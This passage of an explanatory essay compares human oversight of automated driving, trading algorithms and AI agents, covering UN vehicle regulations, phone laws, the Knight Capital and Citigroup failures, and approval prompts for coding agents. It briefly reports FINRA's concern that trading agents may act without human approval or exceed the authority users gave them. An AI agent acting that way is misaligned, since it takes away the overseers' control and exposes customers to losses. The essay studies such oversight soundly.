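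The opposing view is that better systems make watching harder. The introduction to the UN regulation warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that this makes hands-off driving dangerous. Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, calls long periods of monitoring followed by a split-second intervention "a recipe for disaster". The NTSB made a similar point after the Tempe crash, and the studies of experienced drivers give this view some support.

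A calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. The crash rate is the rate at which the car makes mistakes that only the driver can correct, multiplied by the share of those mistakes that the driver misses. If a car makes one such mistake every 1,000 km and its driver misses one in 100, it will crash once every 100,000 km.

Now suppose a new version needs the driver to step in only once every 10,000 km. If drivers relax and miss one mistake in 20, there is a crash every 200,000 km, and the new version is twice as safe even though its drivers are five times less reliable. If they miss one in five, there is a crash every 50,000 km, and the better software has made the roads more dangerous. The figures are invented, but they show that safety depends on both how often the software makes mistakes and how often drivers miss them.

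Stricter monitoring would help with only part of the second factor. A shorter gaze limit makes drivers face the road, but ETSC points out that looking ahead doesn't guarantee that a driver is mentally ready. If long periods without a failure make people less vigilant wherever they look, then ETSC's argument is a stronger case against hands-off Level 2 driving in general than for earlier camera-based warnings.

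A more basic problem with loosening the restrictions on drivers of Level 2 cars is that the car may have limits it can't detect. The regulation permits such limits if the manufacturer documents them and justifies to the approval authority why they don't make the system unsafe. A driver looking at a phone in such a car can't count on a takeover request. A manufacturer that wants to let drivers text could instead build a car that recognises when it needs help and gives the driver enough time to respond, and apply for its approval as an eyes-off system.

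Until then, the case for relaxing the rules depends on evidence of how often the car needs its driver and how often the driver fails to act. Manufacturers have to report serious crashes involving these systems to the authorities that approved them, but ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to collect and investigate such cases. Crash reports also leave out near misses in which an attentive driver took over in time, so an authority can't tell from them alone whether a system has few crashes because it rarely needs supervision or because its drivers are still supervising it well.

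## Cars that let the driver look away: UN Regulation 157 and national laws

A driver may read messages on the motorway only if a government has approved the car to drive without supervision and local traffic law lets the driver do something else while the car drives. As with Level 2 cars, the vehicle rules bind only manufacturers, and the introduction to the United Nations text of Regulation 157 leaves drivers' behaviour to traffic rules.

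Regulation 157 and national laws don't always match. A manufacturer can sell the same approved car in many countries, but what its driver may do depends on the country. The car has to obey local traffic rules while it drives, but Regulation 157 doesn't require it to check whether its driver is breaking a phone ban. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to clarify how the system may be switched on in different territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

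### How the car decides that the driver is available

The system may run only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes while bringing itself to a stop, so that it doesn't have to stop in a fast lane.

The driver must switch the system on deliberately and can do so only when seated, belted and available to take over. If the driver then unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a takeover request.

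The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and use of the controls, have each shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. As soon as it deems the driver unavailable, it must give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, and the manufacturer uses these limits in full. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this and another 15 to move from the warning to the request, and it normally has to wait 10 more before it begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, at 130 km/h, it travels almost 2 kilometres. That delay would be alarming in a Level 2 car, but a Level 3 car is still driving itself competently, so the delay matters only if the car meets something it can't handle.

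These checks are meant to detect empty seats and sleeping drivers. They do much less to detect full hands, because a driver with a laptop on their knees and a coffee in one hand can still blink and move their head. In takeover experiments, having to put something down slowed drivers more than looking away did. The car must also detect whether the driver is in an "appropriate driving position", which might rule out a fully reclined seat, but the regulation doesn't mention what the driver is holding.

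### From the takeover request to the stop

A takeover request must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. At the same moment, the car suspends films, games and similar content on its built-in displays. If the driver hasn't taken over within 4 seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still. The car keeps driving during the request, though it may slow down.

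To complete the handover, the driver must take the wheel and the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, which means looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver who grips the wheel while texting fails this check. The driver can still override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel, but a light touch on the wheel won't switch it off.

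Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand the traffic, and this check only partly addresses that problem. The regulation sets no minimum time for looking at the road, and a driver can look straight at a lorry without having worked out how fast it is approaching. To reduce confusion about who is driving, the regulation also says that the car may not automatically switch to continuous steering or speed assistance when the system switches off. The car can reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver adjust, and emergency braking stays on.

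If the driver does nothing, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, but it may reach a hazard sooner. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead will get there in 5.5 seconds. The regulation separately requires the car to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, and this requirement still applies during the wait. The wait gives the driver a chance to take over when the road ahead is clear enough to carry on.

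If the car can change lanes, it must stop where the risk is lowest, such as on a hard shoulder. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane with the hazard lights on. The driver must restart the engine before using the system again, which is a small deterrent to ignoring the request.

### Sudden failures

After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately, without the 10-second wait, and may brake harder than usual. Severe failures include very unlikely faults in essential parts of the system, such as an electronic control unit, and faults in the car itself, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures lead to an immediate stop.

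A single broken sensor does not normally count as a severe failure, so the car has to handle it while prompting the driver to take over. After a severe failure, the regulation allows the system to fall short of its requirements, but the system must still aim for a safe handover. The driver's side activity matters most in this case, because the regulation guarantees neither a minimum time to respond nor a fully working fallback.

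In most emergencies, however, the driver would be too slow to help. Regulation 157 sets a formula for vehicles that cut in. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision in seconds is more than

*closing speed in m/s ÷ 12 + 0.35*

and if the other vehicle had been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. For a car doing 130 km/h and a vehicle cutting in at 58 km/h, the closing speed is 20 metres per second and the threshold is about 2 seconds. The average driver in an urgent takeover experiment needed 2.25 seconds just to make the first input. By then, the two vehicles would already have collided.

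The requirement is weaker for pedestrians, who should not be on these roads. When the car is traveling at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses the road in clear view. Above that speed, it needs only strategies to make a collision less likely.

### The UN resolution on activities other than driving

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, a separate UN body that oversees the international conventions on road traffic, took up the question of what drivers may do while an automated system drives. It had a discussion paper on the subject in 2018, and the introduction to Regulation 157 cites a later draft, still under debate at the time. GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised safety considerations for activities other than driving undertaken by the driver* (2020) records a further revision in December 2020. The forum adopted a resolution on the subject in September 2022.

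Under the forum's resolution, a driver may do something else while the system drives if the activity does not prevent them from responding to a takeover request and is consistent with the system's intended use. The resolution is only advice to governments, so a driver can't rely on it to contest a fine.

A list of activities would have been easier for drivers to follow, but it could not have worked for every car. Whether a driver has time to put away a laptop depends on how much warning the car gives and what it does if nobody responds. Governments also disagree about phones, so they could agree more easily on a general condition than on a list that permitted or banned their use.

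Each condition has a weakness. The first depends on drivers judging their own ability to respond, and in simulator experiments they seemed to judge danger better than how much time they needed to respond. The second gives manufacturers a good deal of influence, because they decide how their systems are meant to be used. If one manufacturer forbids laptops in its manual and another doesn't, using a laptop could violate the resolution in one car but not in the other.

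### Handheld phones in four legal systems

A handheld phone is a good test of national laws because the evidence against it is fairly strong. In direct comparisons, drivers holding a device took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take back control, and the delay was probably greater for the slowest drivers.

| Place | May the driver use a handheld phone while an eyes-off system drives? | What the driver must be able to do |
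|---|---|---|
| Germany | Probably not, but the rules conflict | Stay alert enough to take over without delay |
| Great Britain | No, but built-in screens are allowed | Take control when the car asks |
| Japan | Yes | Notice at once when the system can't continue, and drive properly |
| Florida | Yes, the texting ban does not apply | The exemption sets no condition |

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since 2017, lets drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while a highly automated system drives. They must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the system signals them to. They must also take over if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer be used as intended.

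Under that last duty, the driver has to do more than answer a request. A driver who is reading would probably notice a burst tyre, but one wearing headphones might not hear other cars sounding their horns. Under SAE's definition, as summarised in the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, a Level 3 user is likewise expected to respond to evident failures as well as alerts.

Section 1b does not mention phones. A separate traffic ordinance forbids drivers to pick up or hold an electronic device to use it, with no exception for automated driving, and German law still treats the person who switches on the automation as the driver. But the ordinance also limits drivers to short glances at a device, and section 1b would be almost useless if that limit applied during automated driving. Since an act outranks an ordinance, a driver could argue that section 1b overrides the ban on holding a phone too,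 though it would be more cautious to leave the phone in its holder.

**Great Britain.** In July 2022, the government changed the Highway Code and the rules on screens. Drivers of approved self-driving cars may turn their attention away from the road and watch content on the built-in display, but they may not use a handheld phone. The government based this distinction on research that phones are more distracting. The British rule fits the experimental evidence better than the other three laws do, although the main problem may be holding the phone rather than the phone itself.

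The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge". *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report published by the British government, describes this as a person in the vehicle who could operate the controls but is not driving. They don't have to monitor the road but must be ready to take control when the car signals them to. While the system drives, the user-in-charge is generally protected from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company named in the car's authorisation is responsible instead.

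According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the full authorisation scheme has not yet started. In 2025, the government set a target of starting it in the second half of 2027. Until it starts, the permission to look away applies to few cars, if any. Ministers still have time to decide exactly how the phone ban will apply to someone who does not legally count as driving.

**Japan.** Since April 2020, the Road Traffic Act has exempted drivers from its bans on using a handheld phone and staring at a screen while an automated system drives within its approved conditions. The exemption applies only while the driver is able to notice immediately that those conditions have ended and to drive properly. This requirement is close to the time-budget condition, but it leaves the driver to decide whether a phone call or a long email is compatible with it. A police officer who sees a driver holding a phone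 can't tell whether the driver meets the requirement, at least until something goes wrong.

**Florida.** The state's texting law does not apply to a person in an autonomous vehicle while the automated driving system is on. Florida also treats the system as the vehicle's operator when judging compliance with traffic law, as *Automated Driving Roles* explains. In California, by contrast, the person in the driver's seat remains the operator. Florida's texting exemption makes sense for a robotaxi, whose passengers have no duty to respond, but it also seems to cover a Level 3 car without requiring the driver to be ready to take over. Of the four laws, Florida's fits the evidence least well.

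The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic may explain part of the disagreement. It requires its members to ban drivers from using handheld phones in a moving vehicle. Germany and the United Kingdom are members, but Japan and the United States are not. Under Article 34 *bis*, which was added later, the requirement that every vehicle have a driver counts as met while an approved system drives. *Automated Driving Roles* points out that this article does not make the system the driver, so it's unclear whether the phone ban still applies to the person in the driver's seat.

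Taking 1.33 seconds longer to take over will seldom cause a crash if the car gives at least 10 seconds' notice and stops safely when nobody responds. The delay is much more dangerous after a severe failure, or if the car fails to detect a hazard. A phone ban therefore gives some protection against the car's worst failures, with little inconvenience to drivers who can use the built-in screen instead.

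But all these bans are aimed at electronic devices. Neither the British nor the German phone rule covers a hardback novel, although it occupies a driver's hands just as a phone does. A rule requiring drivers to keep their hands free would cover both.

### Regulation 185 and the fallback user

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum approved Regulation 185, which covers automated driving in general, including vehicles without driver's controls. UN News reported that it would enter into force in about a month, but a depositary notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives member governments six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force only if no more than one-fifth of them object, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

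The regulation distinguishes automated features that need a "fallback user" (roughly Level 3) from those that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance document, clarifies that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place when they leave the conditions they were designed for. A manufacturer therefore could not justify stopping somewhere less safe because someone was in the driver's seat.

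*Automated Driving Roles*, citing the UN texts, says the fallback user must be inside the vehicle, so a remote operator doesn't qualify. The user must be correctly seated and able to take over, and must be touching the steering control before the handover finishes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the parallel global technical regulation by the company Autocrypt, adds that the system must first verify that the user is ready. If the user is missing or doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

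Touching the wheel is weak evidence that a driver is ready to take over, because the driver's other hand may be holding a phone. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed a different test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the user would have to be physically in a position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. A driver would presumably pass by braking gently for the car ahead, but not by only resting a hand on the wheel.

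The regulation also requires the user to look at something relevant to driving. An earlier proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), listed the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display as relevant zones. Under that proposal, looking at one zone might be enough in some situations. Including the instruments is surprising, since UN Regulation 171 never counts them as relevant for the driver of a Level 2 car. A driver about to take over needs to know the car's speed, but the speedometer doesn't show the traffic. The autumn proposal would let the user's gaze cover several relevant areas.

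Regulation 185 appears to be less specific than Regulation 157 about side activities. The same four countries and ETSC asked for a rule that activities provided by the car must stop automatically when the handover begins. Regulation 157 has had this rule from the start. Their proposal exempts activities also allowed during ordinary driving, such as listening to music. They also want warnings that grow stronger if the user does not re-engage, and a gradual handover in which the car can take back control if the user drives unsafely.

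Another of their proposals would clarify when the handover begins. The existing text leaves it unclear whether an early notice to get ready counts as the start. The ambiguity would matter more if the screens had to go dark at that point. Under the proposal, an early notice would not count, so a driver given a minute's warning could keep watching a film until the handover began.

These gaps exist partly because the regulation relies more on manufacturers' safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explains in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer could still decide to suspend films during a handover and use this as evidence that its system is safe. This approach suits fast-changing technology, but assessors in different countries could accept different arrangements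 for the same activity.

The guidance document is meant to reduce such differences by explaining how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. The working party submitted it to the vehicle forum in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027. A new working group will consider changes to the regulation itself, including on activities other than driving and how a fallback user resumes control. The group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to produce draft proposals.

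### The cars that drivers could buy

Few people have been able to use these permissions. Honda was first, in March 2021, with a Legend saloon that could drive itself in slow motorway traffic. Drivers in Japan could watch television or a film on the navigation screen while it did so. Honda leased only 100 of the cars there, and production of the model ended soon afterwards.

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic, and from 2025 a new version worked at up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. Mercedes let drivers browse the internet, play games and watch films on the central display, but not sleep, leave the driver's seat or keep looking behind them. The company also offered the system in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph.

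BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series, sold in Germany for use at up to 60 km/h. It also worked in the dark, and BMW advertised that drivers could make phone calls or stream video while using it.

The low speeds made the safety problem much easier. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 163 metres from 130 km/h. But the low speeds also made the product less attractive, since it let drivers look away mainly in traffic jams. In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that the revised S-Class would come without Drive Pilot for the time being, citing low demand and high costs, and BMW was reportedly dropping its system from the revised 7 Series. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved the launch of a similar system in 2025.

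Other companies are still pursuing eyes-off driving. General Motors has announced it for the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. In December 2025, China approved two Level 3 models, from Changan and Arcfox, for limited routes in Chongqing and Beijing. Designated companies operate the cars under a pilot scheme, so private buyers could not simply order one.

Both German manufacturers have kept developing Level 2 systems, which do more of the driving each year. A car with such a system may handle most of a journey, but the driver is still legally required to watch the road throughout. These cars are cheaper to build than eyes-off cars because the manufacturer doesn't need to guarantee that the system will detect when it reaches its limits.

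### Can someone who looks away be a safe backup?

Some researchers think cars should not rely on a driver who may look away but must take over when asked. Drivers need to know what is happening around them to take over safely, and they lose track of this when they watch a film. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) cites researchers, including the human-factors specialist Mica Endsley, who want drivers kept "in the loop" until automation no longer needs them for any safety-critical handover. This would mean skipping Level 3 and going straight from cars that drivers must watch to cars that never need a driver's help in an emergency.

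The same study explores a compromise in which a display projected onto the windscreen draws drivers' eyes back towards the road while they do something else. This might keep them roughly aware of the traffic. But the more often the display makes them look up, the less they can enjoy a film, and it would not protect them if they learned to ignore it.

The usual answer to the objection is that an eyes-off car must not depend on the driver for safety. The FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. If the car handles emergencies itself and stops when nobody responds, the driver's main job is to take over where the car can't continue, for example beyond the motorway exit. A slow response would delay the trip and annoy the drivers behind, but would not usually cause a crash.

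Regulation 157 largely achieves this with its rules on blocked lanes, cut-ins and planned exits. The autumn proposals for Regulation 185 would go further and rule out a handover when time is too short, because the proposers want to avoid handing control to someone who is unprepared and can't take it safely.

The answer is weakest in three situations. After a severe failure, the fallback may be damaged too, and a quick human response could prevent a crash. A car that stops in a live lane is a hazard to others until someone moves it. And if the car fails to detect a hazard, it won't prompt the driver to take over. A ban on films would help with undetected hazards only if drivers watched the road instead, and studies of Level 2 cars suggest that many would not.

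The two sides therefore disagree about how often these situations occur and in how many of them an attentive person would prevent a crash. If a manufacturer can show that they are extremely rare, the benefit of a system that doesn't depend on constant vigilance outweighs the loss of the human backup. If it can't, the car isn't ready for drivers who look away, however quickly they put down their phones. Approval authorities could test this by disabling important parts of the system on a closed track while the person in the driver's seat reads, and counting how many cars stop safely without help.

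## Trading algorithms: staff who must be able to stop them

When another vehicle cuts in, an eyes-off car has to avoid it without the driver's help, because the driver would respond too late. On a stock exchange, almost everything happens too fast for a person to respond in time. In August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. At that rate, it would have made more than 3,000 trades in the time an average driver takes to respond to an urgent takeover request.

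Nobody can check individual trades at that speed, so software has to refuse orders that are too large or too far from the market price. Staff have to notice suspicious patterns that the software misses, such as a position that keeps growing for no known reason, and halt the system.

The time-budget condition needs adjusting for trading because a faulty algorithm usually loses money steadily, whereas a car crash happens at one moment. The total loss depends on how much the algorithm loses per minute and how long it runs before someone stops it. If it could lose $10 million a minute and the firm can afford to lose $20 million, someone has to stop it within two minutes. If no one can act that quickly, the firm needs software that halts trading automatically.

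### The European rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the main European requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. While a firm is sending orders to exchanges, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading. This includes trading by clients who use the firm's access to the exchanges.

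The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it, and so must the firm's risk managers or an independent risk control team. An outside company can do the independent monitoring, but the people doing it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Uber, by contrast, was free to remove the second person from its test cars.

The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. The European Union's companion rules for exchanges set the same limit, on the grounds that alerts must be this fast to be effective. The regulation sets no such limit for the people who receive the alerts. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for acting "as soon as possible".

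The regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client, so that it can cancel only the faulty ones. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades that have already gone through, and it may not stop the algorithm from sending new orders. Firms must therefore also be able to shut down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market.

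Several safeguards work even if nobody is paying attention. Software must block orders with unusual prices or sizes and limit how many messages the firm sends to an exchange. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

The regulation does not restrict what else staff may do while monitoring, so a trader can answer emails, read the news or run several other algorithms. The regulation requires only that staff be reachable and able to act. Exchanges and regulators must be able to contact them at all times, and the firm must periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Its continuity plans must also cover staff being unavailable.

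### The American rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. They must have risk controls and supervisory procedures designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would put a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The firm must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

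The American rule relies more on software than the European regulation does. It requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of executed trades, but it sets no deadline for alerts and does not require a second, independent monitor or a kill function. It also does not restrict side activities.

The SEC can read specific duties into the rule's general wording after something goes wrong. In its case against Knight, it concluded that the firm should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, although the rule does not mention disconnection.

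### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fault was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

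The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, the server kept sending new orders to the market without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders.

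The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and lost over $460 million.

Staff could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC found that the losses might have been avoided if Knight had made the emails part of its monitoring. A ban on side activities would not have helped, because even employees hard at work could have ignored emails that nobody had told them to treat as urgent.

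After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to orders. But the monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the account's limit, so staff had to know the limit already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly work out where this one came from.

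The account's limit was $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached an automatic limit almost at once. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their loss limits.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. They had reason to suspect the new software, since the trouble began on the day it went into use, but removing it would help only if they were right. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading without anyone having to know the cause.

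Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. The actual loss did not build up evenly, partly because the attempted fix made the problem worse. If the early minutes cost less than average, a five-minute response would have saved more.

Even a 20-minute response would have saved Knight about $256 million at the average rate of loss. A three-minute delay before disconnecting the router would have cost about $31 million, far less than the firm lost while its staff looked for the fault. Staff needed permission to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards. That decision is hard to make on the spot, because the router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares and disconnecting it would have interrupted service to customers.

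### Citigroup's mistaken sale

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London entered the wrong order, and an algorithm then executed it largely as designed. Two British regulators investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

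| Time on 2 May 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | A desk that usually monitors clients' orders takes over monitoring of the bank's own orders, because the usual team is on leave |
| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up shows 711 warnings, and the trader overrides those that can be overridden |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts processing the orders, and the monitoring desk receives 284 alerts within six seconds |
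| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |

The pop-up showed only 18 of the 711 warnings at a time, and the system did not require the trader to scroll through the other 39 screens to read the rest. It offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader pressed the second without scrolling down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) concluded that the warnings were of limited use because traders could easily click through them.

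The trader had also made a check that seemed to confirm the order. Because a data feed was down, the system multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price and showed −58,000,000, so the trader saw the expected number. Because of the same fault, the most useful warning, about the value of the whole basket, showed only that the system could not find the value. It was also at the bottom of the list. A final confirmation box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

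The trader was looking at the right screen and still approved the order, and nothing in the regulators' accounts suggests that a phone or a conversation distracted the trader. Designers of coding agents that ask users for approval should worry that the same could happen with their tools.

Limits that the trader could not override had already removed $248 billion from the basket, and the trading system rejected another $7 billion. The algorithm began selling the remaining $189 billion, but it was designed to spread its sales over the day, and other automatic controls suspended most of the orders. The bank therefore sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what the algorithm had received. A major European share index still fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

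The halt came 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the algorithm started. Most of that time passed before anyone realised the bank had made a mistake. The trader discovered it by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked another trade correctly. It then took about three and a half minutes, and several attempts, to find and cancel the faulty order.

Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute the algorithm ran. If the desk that received the 284 alerts had cancelled the order within two minutes, the loss at that rate would have been about $7 million.

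### Monitoring staff with other work to do

The alerts arrived about as fast as the European regulation requires, but the desk covering for the absent team did not escalate them. When the market fell, the desk answered clients' questions about the fall, called other trading desks and checked newswires to find the cause, although the alerts on its own monitoring system would have pointed to it.

Helping clients was part of that desk's normal job, quite unlike watching a television show while driving. But it was still a side activity to monitoring the bank's own orders, and a rule against phones and newspapers would have allowed it.

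A second team monitored trading for signs of disorder, but its system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no answer and followed up four hours later. Having two groups of monitors made little difference because neither raised the alarm in time.

The bank had an earlier warning about how its alerts worked. In May 2018, the desk that later covered for the absent team missed an alert about a rejected sell order until an auction had closed, and the bank lost $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so staff dealt with them one after another.

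The regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. They put particular weight on the London desk's lack of a software limit on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. Citigroup introduced a $4 billion limit in London 11 days after the error. It also reduced the limit for each stock in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million.

These limits would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but someone still has to notice smaller errors. A $3 billion basket would be about 50 times what the trader intended, yet it would fall within the new total limit and go through if no single stock exceeded its own limit.

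A more useful rule than a list of forbidden activities would require that anyone covering for an absent colleague can put their usual work aside when an alert arrives, and would set a maximum response time. The European regulation already requires firms to test every year whether their controls can cope with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. Firms could also send realistic test alerts on ordinary mornings and on holidays, and time how long it takes someone to stop the algorithm.

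### AI agents that trade

Firms and private investors can now use agents built on language models, which may read the news, decide what to buy and place the order. The European regulation predates these agents and doesn't mention language models, but European law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include the agents. Under the FCA's summary of the definition, a computer algorithm has to determine something about an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention.

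An agent that trades by itself seems to fit that definition, so an investment firm using one would probably need real-time monitoring and a kill function. The regulation exempts algorithms from its testing requirements if they only make investment decisions and a person places the resulting orders by non-automated means. That exemption makes sense if the person considers each order, but it offers little protection if the person approves orders as quickly as the Citigroup trader dismissed warnings.

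In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, applies its existing rules to AI agents. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the risks that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reason in such complicated steps that their actions are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. It does not specify how quickly that person should be able to step in or what else that person may do in the meantime.

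Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, later described how firms were starting to use agents and asked them to share their approaches, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, makes more specific suggestions. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), these include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. A quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

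Clear shutdown authority would address the problem that Knight's staff faced. Keeping agents out of trading systems goes further, since an agent that can't place orders doesn't need someone ready to stop it within minutes. But these are only suggestions, and some brokers are offering agents that trade for their customers.

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers questioned the SEC about investor protection after the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* identifies them as Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. The lawmakers also asked about brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

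These products can make a private customer the overseer, without the monitoring desk or independent risk team that a bank has. FINRA's suggestions are for firms and don't cover whether a customer should watch the agent, wait for alerts or check its trades in the evening. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, but an agent could still lose most of the customer's savings through a series of trades that each stay within the limit.

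How closely a customer needs to watch a trading agent depends on how fast it can lose money. A customer can reasonably review two proposed trades a day after dinner, but will probably start approving them unread if the agent proposes fifty an hour. If the agent trades without asking, a customer who is at work or asleep can't be expected to stop it in time. A broker could instead let the customer set a daily loss limit and halt the agent automatically when it reaches that limit. The customer would then not have to watch the agent all day, though a sudden fall in prices could still push the loss past the limit.

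## Coding agents: approving, watching or leaving them to run

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and changing files, running commands and using online services. After a request such as "fix the login page", it chooses a tool, uses it and reads the result. It repeats this until it finishes, needs input from the programmer or is interrupted. A programmer who leaves it running overnight depends on limits set beforehand, much like a customer who gives a trading agent a daily loss limit.

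These stretches of work, or turns, are mostly short. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A programmer may therefore have anywhere from less than a minute to most of an hour for other work.

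### Three ways to oversee an agent

The most cautious way to oversee a coding agent is to approve each risky action. At an approval prompt, the agent waits for the programmer to allow or refuse something, such as running a command or contacting a website. The programmer can therefore take a phone call or go to bed without putting anything at risk. A side activity does harm only if it makes the programmer answer carelessly. The prompts will interrupt it constantly, though. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

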